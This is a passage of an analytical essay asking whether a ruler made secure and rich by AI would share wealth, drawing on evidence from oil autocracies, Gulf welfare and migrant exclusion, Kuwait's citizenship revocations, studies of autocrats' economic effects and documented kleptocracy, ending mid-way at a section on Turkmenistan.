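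The ideal comparison is between an oil-rich country and the same country without oil, which nobody can observe. A few studies come closer by controlling only for conditions that existed before the oil, and they find that resources improve human development. Eibl and Hertog's main model also controls for GDP, but they ran a version without control variables, and their difference-in-differences model controls only for fixed features such as terrain and early history.

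These two comparisons are useful for different parts of the AI question. Comparing an oil state with itself before it became rich helps show whether ordinary people would be better off under a very rich ruler than under a poor one. The favourable studies offer some encouragement, and even the model of a ruler with 1,000 supporters predicts some gain. Comparing oil states with equally rich countries helps show how much of the new wealth reaches the public, and on that test oil states do badly.

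An average would also hide the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, because the two would partly cancel out. In *A Paradox of Plenty*, Basedau studied 37 oil-producing developing countries and found that those with very high oil revenue were remarkably stable. He distinguished states that distribute money on a large scale from states that rely on patronage, and described Equatorial Guinea and Gabon as deviant cases that needed more research. Some autocrats in the mineral-rich post-Soviet states also spend heavily on welfare while others do not, and the Berkeley dissertation *From well to welfare* examines why.

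Eibl and Hertog describe work by Nimah Mazaheri, who followed yearly changes in developing countries since 1990 and found that oil was associated with more welfare where protests were peaceful and less where they were violent. This could still be consistent with the Omani case, because fighting can close schools for a few years even if the government later builds more of them. In Eibl and Hertog's results, the gains usually took several years to appear.

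### Hiring people or repressing them

Ali and Elbadawi's work bears more directly on whether a ruler would be generous once generosity became cheap. They examined why the small, rich Gulf monarchies employed so many citizens in government, while populous Arab oil exporters relied more on their security forces. In Kuwait, 91 percent of employed nationals worked for the government between 1985 and 1992. The government employed about 57 percent of workers in Algeria in 1990 and 34 percent in Egypt in 1992.

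In their model a ruler can prevent a revolt by handing out government jobs or by paying for a security apparatus. Jobs have to make citizens at least as well off as they would expect to be if they revolted, so the cost per person is the chance that a revolt succeeds multiplied by what citizens think life in a democracy would be worth. Security forces cost a fixed share of the country's resource income. Ali and Elbadawi chose a share because armed men could seize the money themselves, and the temptation grows with the sum. The ruler therefore prefers jobs when

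resource income per person > (chance of success × value of life in a democracy) / security forces' share

Suppose a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success, citizens value life in a democracy at $10,000 each, and security forces demand 25 percent of resource income. Buying people off then costs $3,000 a head, whatever the ruler's income. If resource income is $4,000 a head, the security forces cost only $1,000, so the ruler represses. If resource income is $20,000 a head, the security forces cost $5,000, so the ruler hands out jobs instead. The ruler switches from repression to jobs at $12,000. In a more realistic version, where security forces only make revolt less likely to succeed, rulers with middling resource income pay for security forces and also hire some people.

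In the imaginary AI-rich country, with an income of $1 million per resident, jobs would still cost $3,000 a head and security forces would cost $250,000. This comparison supports the hopeful side only under two assumptions, both of which AI could undermine. The first is that guards must receive a share of the income. Machines would not need a share, and if they could protect the ruler for $500 a head, repression would be cheaper than jobs at every level of wealth.

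The other assumption is that citizens' hopes for democracy do not rise with the country's income. Ali and Elbadawi defend it on the grounds that ordinary people often do not know how much their government earns, and that Saudi Arabia has treated the figure as a state secret. The ruler in the model is generous partly because citizens expect so little. If they expected an equal share of the wealth after a successful revolt, buying them off in the example would cost 30 percent of resource income, against 25 percent for security forces, and the ruler would always choose repression.

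In practice, rulers with more resource income per person pay more people. Ali and Elbadawi used data from 87 countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that an extra dollar of resource income per citizen was associated with about 10 cents more in government pay per citizen. The same share would be a lot of money under AI abundance, but nobody has data on countries anywhere near that rich. The result is also about jobs, which a government can take away from people who cause trouble, and which a ruler with an AI economy would have to invent.

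They also found that resource income was associated with a lower chance of regime change only above about $317 per person, slightly more than Egypt received in 2007. They interpret this as the income at which rulers can afford to buy off a revolt. But the link between resource income and government pay was about the same in poorer and richer countries, so rulers did not suddenly become generous above a certain income.

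The typical Gulf monarchy scored 6.1 on a scale of physical repression from 0 (worst) to 8 (best), while the typical populous Arab exporter scored about 2.8. The scale covers torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, so a country can score well without a free press or any public say in who governs. The scores also compare countries with one another, whereas Eibl and Hertog measured how each country changed after a threat, so a Gulf state could become more repressive than before and still be less repressive than Iraq.

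Affordability alone does not easily explain why Equatorial Guinea's ruler did not buy off the population as Oman's did. The two countries had about the same resource income per person, so similar rulers with similar costs should have acted in much the same way. Ali and Elbadawi's results also seem to conflict with the claim that threats make rulers generous, because in their data a higher predicted chance of regime change went with lower government pay. They see this as consistent with rulers choosing repression when it does more to reduce the danger. Their measure covers any large change in how democratic or autocratic a country is, not only challenges from mass movements, so the two studies may be describing different dangers.

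### Norway

Norway's government shared its oil wealth without a rebellion to persuade it. When Phillips Petroleum found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in December 1969, Norwegian men and women had both had the right to vote for more than half a century, and a national insurance scheme with pensions for everyone had been running since 1967. The country therefore already had a welfare state, and voters who could defend it, when the oil money arrived.

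Norway's voters and Oman's rebels both gave the people in power a reason to care how everyone else lived. Norwegians could do so every four years without violence and without the government responding with more police. Elections also gave them a way to object when spending fell short, which Omanis did not gain when they got clinics.

Venezuela became an oil producer under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, decades before electoral democracy took hold in 1958. Rentier state theorists say its elected governments before Hugo Chávez spent oil money broadly on the population. So voters may be able to get a share of oil wealth even when democracy comes after oil, although Venezuela's democracy, unlike Norway's, did not survive.

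## Who is left out of the benefits in rich autocracies

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates built their welfare states for citizens, but most of their residents are foreigners. National averages combine the two groups. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates from life expectancy, schooling and income per head and expresses as a score between 0 and 1.

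The table compares seven autocracies with Norway. Income per head is in 2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices. The income figures, 2023 scores and ranking gaps come from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025). The last column gives 2025 scores from the next edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026. The ranking gap is a country's world rank by income minus its rank by HDI. Qatar ranked 4th by income and 43rd by HDI, so its gap is −39.

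| Country | Income per head, 2023 | HDI, 2023 | Ranking gap, 2023 | HDI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $112,710 | 0.970 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Qatar | $105,353 | 0.886 | −39 | 0.898 |
| Brunei | $75,827 | 0.837 | −51 | 0.892 |
| United Arab Emirates | $71,142 | 0.940 | −4 | 0.950 |
| Kuwait | $56,612 | 0.852 | −29 | 0.857 |
| Saudi Arabia | $50,299 | 0.900 | −7 | 0.922 |
| Turkmenistan | $17,716 | 0.764 | −9 | 0.761 |
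| Equatorial Guinea | $12,762 | 0.674 | −24 | 0.668 |

All seven autocracies rank lower on human development than on income, though some still do very well. In the 2026 UN ranking, the United Arab Emirates shares 12th place with Finland, and Saudi Arabia is just ahead of Italy. Kuwait ranks 18 places below Estonia, although its income per head is well above the $41,653 that Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026) gives for Estonia.

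### What the averages hide

Income per head is national income divided by the number of residents, so oil revenue that a government saves abroad, spends on tanks or gives to the ruler's family counts as much as wages do.

The HDI would be a poor guide to life under AI abundance because it counts average income, regardless of who receives it. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) cap the income part of the score at $75,000 per head. If Equatorial Guinea's income had been a hundred times higher in 2023, with life expectancy and schooling unchanged, its score would have been about 0.749 instead of 0.674. That would have moved it from 133rd place to about 103rd, even if the president had kept all the extra money.

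Foreign residents distort the averages in a different way. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) puts Kuwait's population at 4.5 million, of whom about 1.5 million are citizens. At $56,612 per head, national income is about $255 billion. If each of the 3 million foreigners received $15,000 of it, about $140,000 would remain per citizen, including whatever the state keeps, and the average would describe neither group.

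Foreign workers also make schooling figures hard to interpret. People in Qatar live almost as long as Norwegians, 82.4 years against 83.3, and most of the difference between the two countries' scores comes from education. Adults in Qatar average 10.8 years of schooling and adults in Norway 13.1. But a labourer who left school at 12 in Nepal lowers Qatar's average, and Qatar's government had no part in his education. A large foreign workforce does not always lower the average. Adults in the United Arab Emirates average 13.0 years, perhaps because the country also attracts many graduates. Kuwait's average is only 7.6 years, lower than Equatorial Guinea's 8.3.

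The ranking gap also depends on how recently a country became rich. The only country with a wider gap than Brunei in 2023 was Guyana, at −54. Guyana holds competitive elections, but its oil income arrived so recently that health and schooling had little time to catch up. Data revisions can also be large. Most of Brunei's apparent rise from 0.837 to 0.892 in two years must be a revision, because the newer edition has its score growing by only 0.17 percent a year since 2010, which implies a score of about 0.870 in 2010. Turkmenistan's figures deserve particular caution because its government publishes little that outsiders can check.

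The table is decent evidence that some autocracies keep the average resident healthy. Finding out who gets the oil money requires looking at citizens and foreigners separately.

### What citizens receive

Gulf citizens get much of their share of the oil money as public salaries. In the mid-2020s, roughly four in five employed Kuwaitis worked for the government, compared with the 91 percent that Ali and Elbadawi reported for around 1990.

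Kuwaiti citizens also get free schooling and health care, and cheap fuel, water and electricity. A married couple can borrow 70,000 dinars, about $230,000, interest-free to build a home. The state provides the land, though families may wait many years for it. Qatar charges its citizens nothing for water and electricity at home.

In the mid-2020s a Kuwaiti employee could claim 50 dinars a month for each child, or 2,400 dinars a year (about $7,800) for four children. Kuwait's minimum wage for private companies, set in 2017, was 75 dinars a month, or 900 dinars for a year of full-time work. A Kuwaiti family with four children could therefore receive, in child allowances alone, more than two and a half times what a foreign labourer on the minimum wage earned in a year.

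Almost all of this is excludable, and very little of it goes to people whose support the emir must keep. Kuwait's winning coalition probably consists of senior members of the ruling family, commanders of the security forces and some powerful merchants. Even a generous count would leave well over a million citizens outside it. The basic selectorate model does not predict transfers to outsiders on this scale.

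Most of these citizens live well materially. They come closest of any population today to living comfortably on wealth that their own work does little to produce, so they are the best existing example for the hopeful view. Several Gulf governments have begun to trim the benefits, but what remains is still generous compared with what the people around these citizens get.

### Residents who get little of it

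Foreigners make up two-thirds of Kuwait's population. Estimates for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates range from about three-quarters to nearly nine-tenths. Some are bankers, surgeons and engineers on high salaries, but many more are builders, drivers, guards, cleaners and maids from South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa.

Migrant workers share the public goods. A Bangladeshi builder in Doha walks the same safe streets as a Qatari and gets the same protection from invasion. But he has no claim to a government job, a housing loan or free electricity. In practice he cannot become a citizen, and his children would not become citizens by being born there.

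A foreign worker's right to stay usually depends on an employer, who vouches for him under a sponsorship system known in Arabic as *kafala*. His residence permit is tied to that job. In the system's strict form, he needs the employer's permission to change jobs or even to leave the country. If he walks out, the employer can report him for absconding, which can lead to arrest and deportation. A worker whose wages are months late may therefore keep working, because complaining puts his right to stay at risk.

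Qatar, under heavy criticism before it hosted the 2022 football World Cup, changed this system more than its neighbours. It ended exit permits for nearly all workers and, in 2020, let them change jobs without their employer's consent. In 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus 500 for housing and 300 for food where the employer provides neither. Even with both allowances, the minimum comes to about $5,900 a year, less than a tenth of the country's income per head. Rights groups have continued to report unpaid wages and employers who retaliate against people trying to leave.

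The United Arab Emirates banned employers from keeping workers' passports and made it easier to change jobs, but its minimum wage for private companies covers only citizens. In July 2025, Kuwait began requiring foreigners who work for private companies to get an exit permit, with their employer's approval, before they travel. Qatar's experience suggests that outside pressure can improve migrants' treatment even when they have no vote, but Kuwait's shows that a government can tighten control again by decree.

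Defenders of the system can fairly say that migrants choose it. A builder may earn several times as much in Kuwait as at home, and his wages may put his children through school. If Gulf states had to give every newcomer full benefits, they would probably admit far fewer people, and some of the world's poor would lose their best chance of a higher income. This is a good argument for admitting migrants, but not for continuing to exclude people who have lived in a country for 30 years or were born there.

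### How Kuwait redrew the line

Politics partly determines who counts as a citizen. Kuwait's nationality law dates from 1959, and families who failed to register as citizens around that time often became stateless. Their descendants, known as the Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without", number around 100,000. Over the two decades after the law, Kuwait's rulers naturalised large numbers of Bedouin tribespeople, partly to balance urban opponents in parliament, though many tribal politicians later joined the opposition.

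Since 2024, Kuwait's government has been taking citizenship away on a scale unprecedented in the Gulf. By mid-2025, press tallies had reached tens of thousands, more than 2 percent of all citizens. Most were women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaiti men. Kuwait does not allow dual nationality, so many had given up their original citizenship and became stateless.

The campaign has continued through 2026. In June the official gazette published decrees that took citizenship from 2,192 people, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026). Basir's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (2026) gives a figure one higher and reports that the measures extended to dependants who had gained their nationality through the people named. Smaller groups followed, including 25 people in July, 30 in August and 415 in October. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes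 Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026), dated 6 December, reports the latest decision. These five rounds total almost 2,700 people, not counting dependants.

Kuwait's government mainly justifies revoking citizenship by alleging fraud. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) describes a crackdown on citizenships that the authorities say people obtained dishonestly. Arab Times' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 30 people* (2026) reports that the Supreme Committee for Kuwaiti Citizenship Investigation examines the files and that a 1959 law provides the legal basis. The law lets the state revoke citizenship gained through false statements, but also on much vaguer grounds, including the higher interests of the state.

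Some of the alleged fraud is surely real, since Kuwaiti citizenship is worth a great deal of money and people have forged family records to get it. But a woman who married a Kuwaiti and applied openly under the rules of the time deceived nobody, and neither did a child whose grandfather lied on a form in 1970. Kuwaiti courts have traditionally had no power to review decisions about nationality, so people have had little chance to show that the state got the facts wrong. The emir also suspended parliament in May 2024, removing the main place where elected politicians could have objected.

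Public jobs reserved for Kuwaitis, housing loans and the child allowance all depend on citizenship, so someone who loses it can lose them all at once. The government said that many of the women naturalised by marriage could keep their jobs and pensions. This made their position less desperate, but their income became a concession that officials could later withdraw. By the security standard, they went from a fairly safe position to a very weak one without doing anything new.

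Losing citizenship also exposes a person to deportation. A government cannot easily deport its own citizens, so it has to tolerate them, buy them off or imprison them. Taking a critic's citizenship therefore makes all of that critic's other rights easier to remove. Other Gulf monarchies have used this power against whole families. In 2005 Qatar withdrew citizenship from thousands of members of the Ghufran clan, a clan with some members it linked to a failed coup in 1996. It later restored citizenship to many of them.

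### Whether AI wealth would widen the group

An optimist could see these rulers as generous to a defined group. All Gulf citizens get free health care, including babies, pensioners and people who will never be useful to the ruling family. If the only problem is that the group is too small, AI abundance would make it cheap to enlarge. Giving each of Kuwait's 3 million foreigners $5,000 a year would cost $15 billion, or about 6 percent of national income. If income rose a hundredfold, the same payments would cost 0.06 percent of national income.

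Giving foreigners the same benefits as citizens would cost much more than giving them a fixed payment. If citizens' benefits grew in line with national income, equal treatment would triple the bill in a country with Kuwait's population, however rich it became. Citizens would then have to accept smaller shares, or the ruler would have to give up more of the surplus. A ruler might agree to keep foreigners out of poverty but still refuse to make them citizens.

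The oil boom of the 2000s was a small test of whether more money leads rulers to share benefits more widely. Average oil prices more than tripled between 2002 and 2008, yet no Gulf monarchy used the windfall to naturalise its migrant workers, and the monarchies hired more migrants instead. Qatar's population roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, and most of the newcomers were foreigners. The test is imperfect, since the growing number of migrants made inclusion more expensive and the windfall was tiny compared with AI abundance. But it is some evidence that rulers do not extend benefits to more people simply because they can afford to.

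A pessimist would say that rulers decide who belongs according to political usefulness, and that the group would shrink as people became less useful. The naturalisation of the tribes fits this view well. So does the United Arab Emirates' decision in 2021 to open citizenship to selected investors, doctors, scientists and artists. Al-Monitor reports that Kuwait is trying to attract wealthy foreigners as residents even while it takes citizenship from others.

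Kuwait's campaign to revoke citizenship fits this pattern less well. Most of those who lost it were not known opponents, and many were housewives with no political role. Money does not seem to be the main motive either. If each citizen costs the state $30,000 a year, removing 50,000 would save at most $1.5 billion, about 0.6 percent of national income, and less if many kept their salaries. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) names the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar among those affected in October, so wealth was no protection. Ideas about who is truly Kuwaiti probably matter as well.

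A simple inequality helps to separate the two views. A ruler will keep someone in the group when

g + v + e > b

Here b is the yearly cost of the person's benefits, and v is what the ruler gains from the person's work and loyalty. The variable e is the trouble, such as protests, that excluding the person would cause, and g is the most the ruler would pay out of goodwill.

Suppose b is $20,000, v is $15,000, e is $8,000 and g is $200. The left side, v + e + g, is $23,200, which is more than b, so the person stays in. Suppose AI then reduces v to zero and cheap surveillance reduces e to $2,000. If the ruler's goodwill grows in proportion to revenue, as in the logarithmic model used earlier, a hundredfold rise in revenue takes g to $20,000 and the person still stays in. If g stays at $200, the total falls to $2,200, and the ruler would drop the person or, more gently, cut the benefits to about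 $2,000 a year.

The optimistic case therefore holds only if rulers' goodwill toward the people they rule grows faster than their need for and fear of them decline. The Gulf provides little direct evidence on this, because citizens there have never become completely useless or harmless to their rulers. The Gulf does suggest that goodwill can vary greatly between groups. A ruler may, for example, feel real affection for fellow nationals and almost none for the foreigners who clean their houses.

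Migrants in the Gulf also differ from people whom AI might displace. Gulf employers need migrants enough to sponsor their visas, pay them and sometimes lobby for looser rules. A builder who loses his job in Kuwait can usually go home to a country where he is a citizen. If robots took over construction and cleaning, Gulf rulers would have little reason to keep most migrants and could let their permits expire. Income per head would then rise because fewer people would share the same output, and the HDI might rise too.

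Displaced citizens would have no employer to speak for them, but they would have nowhere else to go, and a government would find it harder to get rid of them than migrants. Their citizenship would give them a claim to support that no migrant has, for as long as the ruler recognised it. In Kuwait, people who had been citizens for decades lost their citizenship when officials reopened their files, and a ruler with AI could reopen everyone's files with very little effort.

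## What rulers do with money they do not need to stay in power

Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler with few essential supporters keeps most of the revenue, but not whether that ruler will steal the surplus, waste it or share it. Answering that question requires evidence of what rulers have done when they had surplus money and were free to choose how to use it.

### Whether individual autocrats improve their countries

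Economists have mostly studied whether autocrats make their countries grow. The main difficulty is that a bad ruler can slow growth, but slow growth can also bring a bad ruler to power. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, since heart attacks and plane crashes rarely depend on the state of the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death, then checked whether the change, up or down, was larger than the same country's changes at other times.

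Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed after autocrats died, but found no detectable effect when democratic leaders died. The effects were strongest under autocrats who had no party or legislature to restrain them. The results imply that an autocrat one standard deviation above average, or better than about five in six, adds 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. In Mozambique, income per head fell by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, then grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

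Rulers with few restraints therefore seem to have a large effect on growth, but not reliably a good one. Across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken also found that new leaders changed monetary policy, but their evidence on fiscal policy, which is closer to how rulers use spare money, was ambiguous at best.

Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, doubts that these effects last long enough to explain the famous successes. Using the same data, he found that about two-thirds of any unusual growth after a leader's death disappeared within the next five years, whereas the countries whose growth people credit to benevolent autocrats grew 3 to 4 percentage points faster than the world average for 48 years. He also points out that a ruler's death can coincide with other changes. In Mozambique, neighbouring governments that had backed a rebel army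 lost power, and foreign aid rose to 81 percent of national output by 1992.

In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) counted good and bad autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They credited each of several hundred autocrats with all the growth during his time in office, which makes leaders look better than they were. Even if rulers had no effect, about 2.5 percent would look significantly good by chance and about 2.5 percent significantly bad. Chance could easily explain the 3.3 percent who looked good, but not the 6.8 percent who looked bad.

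They then examined growth around the time these autocrats took office. Growth in the first five or ten years under the apparently good ones was no different from before, so those autocrats had probably inherited it. Growth fell under the bad ones.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping for a wise dictator, but it is only indirect evidence about generosity. A ruler can raise growth and keep the proceeds, or care about the public and not know how to make an economy grow. Easterly notes that even economists admit they know little about how to do that. Paying stipends takes far less skill, so a high failure rate at managing the economy does not imply an equally high failure rate at giving money away.

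### Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore

People who think autocracy can work well usually mention Singapore. Under Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, income per head rose from about $500 in 1965 to nearly $12,000 in 1990, before adjusting for inflation. By then more than four-fifths of the population lived in government-built flats.

Starting from a success like this makes autocracy look better than it is. One of the biases Easterly lists as favouring belief in benevolent autocrats is confusing the chance that a fast-growing country is an autocracy with the chance that an autocracy grows fast. Suppose that 10 of 100 autocracies and 1 of 40 democracies grow very fast. Ten of the 11 fast-growing countries are then autocracies, but someone living under an autocrat has only a one in ten chance of being in a fast-growing country.

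Even a long run of growth is weak evidence of how much a leader contributed, because growth also depends on luck and lasting features of the country. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) borrowed a method that education researchers use to separate a teacher's effect from the noise in pupils' test scores. They shrank each leader's growth record towards that of a typical leader, usually by a factor of about six. If a country outgrew its region by 6 percentage points a year, the best guess would be that its leader contributed about 1 point.

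In Easterly and Pennings's simulations, judging leaders by their countries' growth produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that every leader was equally good. Of about 650 leaders since 1950 who served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect on growth that they could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana, who won regular elections, had the largest positive effect.

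Singapore is also the wrong kind of autocracy for this comparison. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates institutionalised autocracies, where a party, a legislature or the army's own structure limits the ruler, from personalist ones, where one person or a tiny elite decides. It puts Singapore under Lee's People's Action Party in the first group, and Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the second. Between 1961 and 2010, average yearly growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.3 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4 percent in personalist ones. If two countries started equally rich and one grew one percentage point faster each year, it would be 64 percent richer after 50 years.

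Blattman and colleagues also tracked countries that changed their type of government, allowing for earlier trends in income. Moving from democracy to personalist rule was associated with a loss of about 1 percent of national income in the first year. On one measure of personalism, personalist autocracies also had lower school enrolment and more child deaths than institutionalised ones. Only some of their six measures of personalism showed worse outcomes under personalist rule, but wherever autocracies did worse than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the difference. These findings are relevant to AI because a ruler who needed only ten people and a robot army would be personalist.

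Lee also had reasons to treat people well that such a ruler would lack. Singapore has no oil, so the government's income depended on healthy, educated workers whom foreign companies would want to employ. His party had to win elections too, though the rules and the courts favoured it. In 1997, under Lee's successor, the government told voters that districts supporting the party would have their housing blocks improved first.

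Singapore's government faces weak checks on its power, yet it has remained fairly honest for decades and saved money for public use. Investment returns now pay for about a fifth of its budget. Small-coalition rule therefore does not always end in looting, but Singapore's record does not show how often a ruler who needed neither workers nor voters would behave this way.

### Where the money has gone

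Court cases and investigations provide a few firm figures on how rulers and their families used public money. Most other figures are estimates or come from the rulers' own announcements.

| Ruler or family | Use | Sum | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdinand Marcos, Philippines | Swiss bank deposits | $658 million | Philippine Supreme Court, 2003 |
| Teodorin Obiang, son of Equatorial Guinea's president | Mansions, cars and other assets | More than $300 million | US Justice Department |
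| Prince Jefri, brother of the sultan of Brunei | Transfers from the state investment agency | $14.8 billion | Investigation of the agency's accounts |
| Mobutu, Zaire | Personal fortune | About $5 billion | Estimate cited by Rizio and Skali |
| Jean-Bédel Bokassa, Central African Empire | His coronation as emperor, 1977 | $30 million | Estimate cited by Rizio and Skali |
| Félix Houphouët-Boigny, Ivory Coast | A basilica in his home town | About $300 million | Press estimates |
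| King Abdullah, Saudi Arabia | Endowment for a research university | At least $10 billion | Press reports |
| Sheikh Mohammed, Dubai | Endowment for an education foundation | $10 billion | His announcement, 2007 |

The Philippine court compared the Marcos deposits with the couple's known lawful income of about $304,000. The US Justice Department said Obiang had bought his assets on an official salary of less than $100,000 a year. He settled the US case in 2014, and a French court convicted him of embezzlement in 2017. In 2021 the US government announced that $26.6 million from the settlement would pay for vaccines and medicines for Equatorial Guinea's people, which his father's government could have bought with its oil income.

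The hopeful argument assumes that a ruler's desire for luxury is soon satisfied, leaving plenty for everyone else. Luxury was cheap in Equatorial Guinea compared with the country's resource income. Divided among the 2014 population, the ruling family's $300 million in known assets came to a one-time sum of at most a few hundred dollars each, while resource income had averaged more than $8,000 per person every year. The family could have had its cars and mansions and still paid for clean water and vaccinations. Its full fortune is probably larger, but the case suggests that money left over after a ruler's luxuries does not automatically reach the public.

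The Brunei investigation gives an unusually full account of where a surplus went. Investigators found about $40 billion in special transfers out of the state investment agency between 1983 and 1998. Of this, $14.8 billion went to Jefri's accounts, $8 billion to the sultan's and $3.8 billion to government purposes. They could not trace the rest. Jefri maintained that he had done nothing improper, but he agreed to return assets, and in 2007 the Privy Council in London held him to that agreement. Meanwhile, the ordinary state budget gave citizens free schooling and health care, so the ruling family enriched itself on a huge scale while keeping its people in reasonable comfort.

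Prestige projects are harder to classify. Houphouët-Boigny said he paid for the basilica himself and presented it as a gift to the Church. Pope John Paul II agreed to consecrate it in 1990 on condition that a hospital be built nearby. The hospital opened about 25 years later and cost less than a tenth of most estimates for the basilica. Leopold II spent profits from the Congo on grand public buildings in Belgium, where the Congolese could not enjoy them.

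The two endowments are clearer examples of public-spirited spending, because the money was meant to support education and research for decades. But universities and foundations choose whom they help rather than giving every household an income, and they bring the ruler prestige. A ruler who cares about being remembered may prefer a campus with the royal name to a million anonymous stipends, even if the stipends would do more good.

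These examples are not a representative sample. Courts usually expose stolen money after a ruler falls or when a family buys property in a country with independent prosecutors. Rulers publicise their own gifts, and outsiders can rarely check the amounts. The examples show that rulers have spent billions in both ways, but not which is more common.

### What kind of person gains absolute power

80,000 Hours raises a worry about the character of people who seize power, and it applies even if bad traits are rare. Suppose that one adult in 100 enjoys harming others and that such people are 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power. They would make up about 17 percent of those who seized it. Most usurpers would not be cruel, but a one-in-six chance of a cruel ruler is alarming when a single person will control everything.

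There is little direct evidence on how strong this selection is. Jones and Olken found hints that leaders mattered more among autocrats who seized power in a coup than among those who were elected or chosen by a party or predecessor. That could mean that people who seize power vary more in character or face fewer limits, but it does not show that they are worse on average. Easterly adds that a system that produces a well-meaning autocrat may have other good features, so part of what looks like the ruler's virtue may be due to the system that chose him.

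The other worry is that power changes people. Jones and Olken tested one version of this, that rulers become steadily worse for their countries. If they did, growth should have recovered most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest, but time in office did not predict how growth changed. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because growth can hold up while a ruler becomes more callous. Melnick and colleagues found that public goods and freedoms declined under long-serving leaders, but this is not clear evidence that power corrupted those leaders, since the researchers' explanation is that supporters become cheaper to keep.

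Some people reply that power mainly distorts what rulers are told. Subordinates flatter them and hide bad news, so a ruler may do terrible things while believing that all is well. Blattman and colleagues discuss a similar problem, the "dictator's dilemma", in which people censor themselves for fear of reprisal and the ruler loses information he needs. They add that personalist rulers may prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. If distorted information explains most of the damage, AI could help. For example, satellites and software could measure a harvest without relying on officials who are afraid to report a bad one.

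China's Great Leap Forward supports this reply only in part. In 1958 local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain from the countryside based on their figures while peasants starved. But in July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the exaggeration. Mao denounced and dismissed him, and the famine went on for about two more years. A ruler who punishes people for giving him good information could equally train an AI adviser to please him.

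Dictators' values may also be no worse than average, and they may behave badly because nobody can stop them. That would slightly strengthen the hopeful case, since ordinary people give to charity. Americans donate about 2 percent of national output each year, the same share that would pay for $20,000 stipends in the imaginary country. But much of that money goes to churches and universities that the donors use themselves. An average person who gained absolute power might well be generous first to relatives, friends and fellow believers.

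### When kindness and cruelty both become cheap

AI wealth would make it as affordable for rulers to act on hatred as on goodwill. Suppose the ruler of the imaginary country wants to track and confine a minority of 500,000 people, at $10,000 per person per year. This costs $5 billion a year, which is 5 percent of revenue before AI and 0.05 percent after revenue rises a hundredfold.

Persecution used to have other drawbacks for rulers. When Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority in 1972, he drove out the owners of many of the country's shops and factories, and the economy suffered badly. A ruler whose machines produced nearly everything would lose almost nothing by doing the same. He would also need fewer accomplices. The Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, had to recruit and control thousands of guards and soldiers.

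Fanatics can deprive people of comfort without hating them. The Khmer Rouge abolished money and markets on principle. A ruler who believed that stipends made people idle or sinful would refuse to pay them however rich the state became.

The same ruler could also be both kind and cruel. If he paid the other 9.5 million residents $20,000 each and imprisoned the minority, average income would look excellent. He could resume the payments after a bad year, but he could not bring back anyone he had killed. It is therefore too hopeful to consider only how cheap generosity becomes. We also have to weigh the chance that a ruler has some goodwill against the chance that he, or a less kindly ruler, wants somebody to suffer.

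### Rulers under threat and rulers who are safe

Nearly all the rulers in these studies could have lost power, which gave some of them a reason to steal. Mobutu's foreign wealth, for example, would have been useful in exile. The model in *No Country for Old Men* predicts that growth slows when age or political danger shortens a dictator's time horizon, and data on dictators in 116 countries support this prediction. A ruler whom AI made safe would have less need for money abroad and more reason to invest for the long term.

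Longer horizons would mainly help the economy grow, though, and AI abundance already assumes enormous output. A patient ruler might build better power stations and still share none of the proceeds. Safety would also remove the pressures that led some rulers to spend on the public. Qaboos built schools and clinics in Oman during a rebellion, and Lee needed both workers and votes. Evidence from threatened rulers therefore probably exaggerates both how much a secure ruler would hide abroad and how much he would spend on the public.

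Brunei may be the closest existing case of a rich and secure ruler. The sultan has reigned since 1967 under a state of emergency that followed a failed revolt in 1962, and he pays for a British Gurkha battalion stationed in the country. His citizens live comfortably, which supports the view that a safe ruler may share his wealth. Yet he and his brother received six times as much from the special transfers as the investigators could trace to government purposes. He also still relies on Bruneians to staff his ministries and police, so his record does not show how a ruler would treat people he did not need.

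## Whether AI wealth would make generosity last longer than oil wealth did

A ruler who shares a surplus this year can stop next year. Someone who lives on a stipend needs to know whether it will still arrive in 30 years, and rich autocrats have cut benefits that they or their predecessors had promised to keep.

### Why a ruler cannot guarantee a stipend

Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. It arises when someone would gain if others believed his promise, but everyone can see that he will be free to break it later. An employer who promises a pension can sign a contract, and a court can make him pay. No court can force a ruler whom no one can remove to keep his promise, so he can stop paying people whenever he chooses.

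The problem can hurt the ruler too. Suppose he offers rebels a lifelong income if they hand in their weapons. Once disarmed, they could not make him pay, so they may refuse the offer even if he means it.

A ruler who needs or fears people may still keep a promise to them, because breaking it would cost him more.

### Turkmenistan's free utilities

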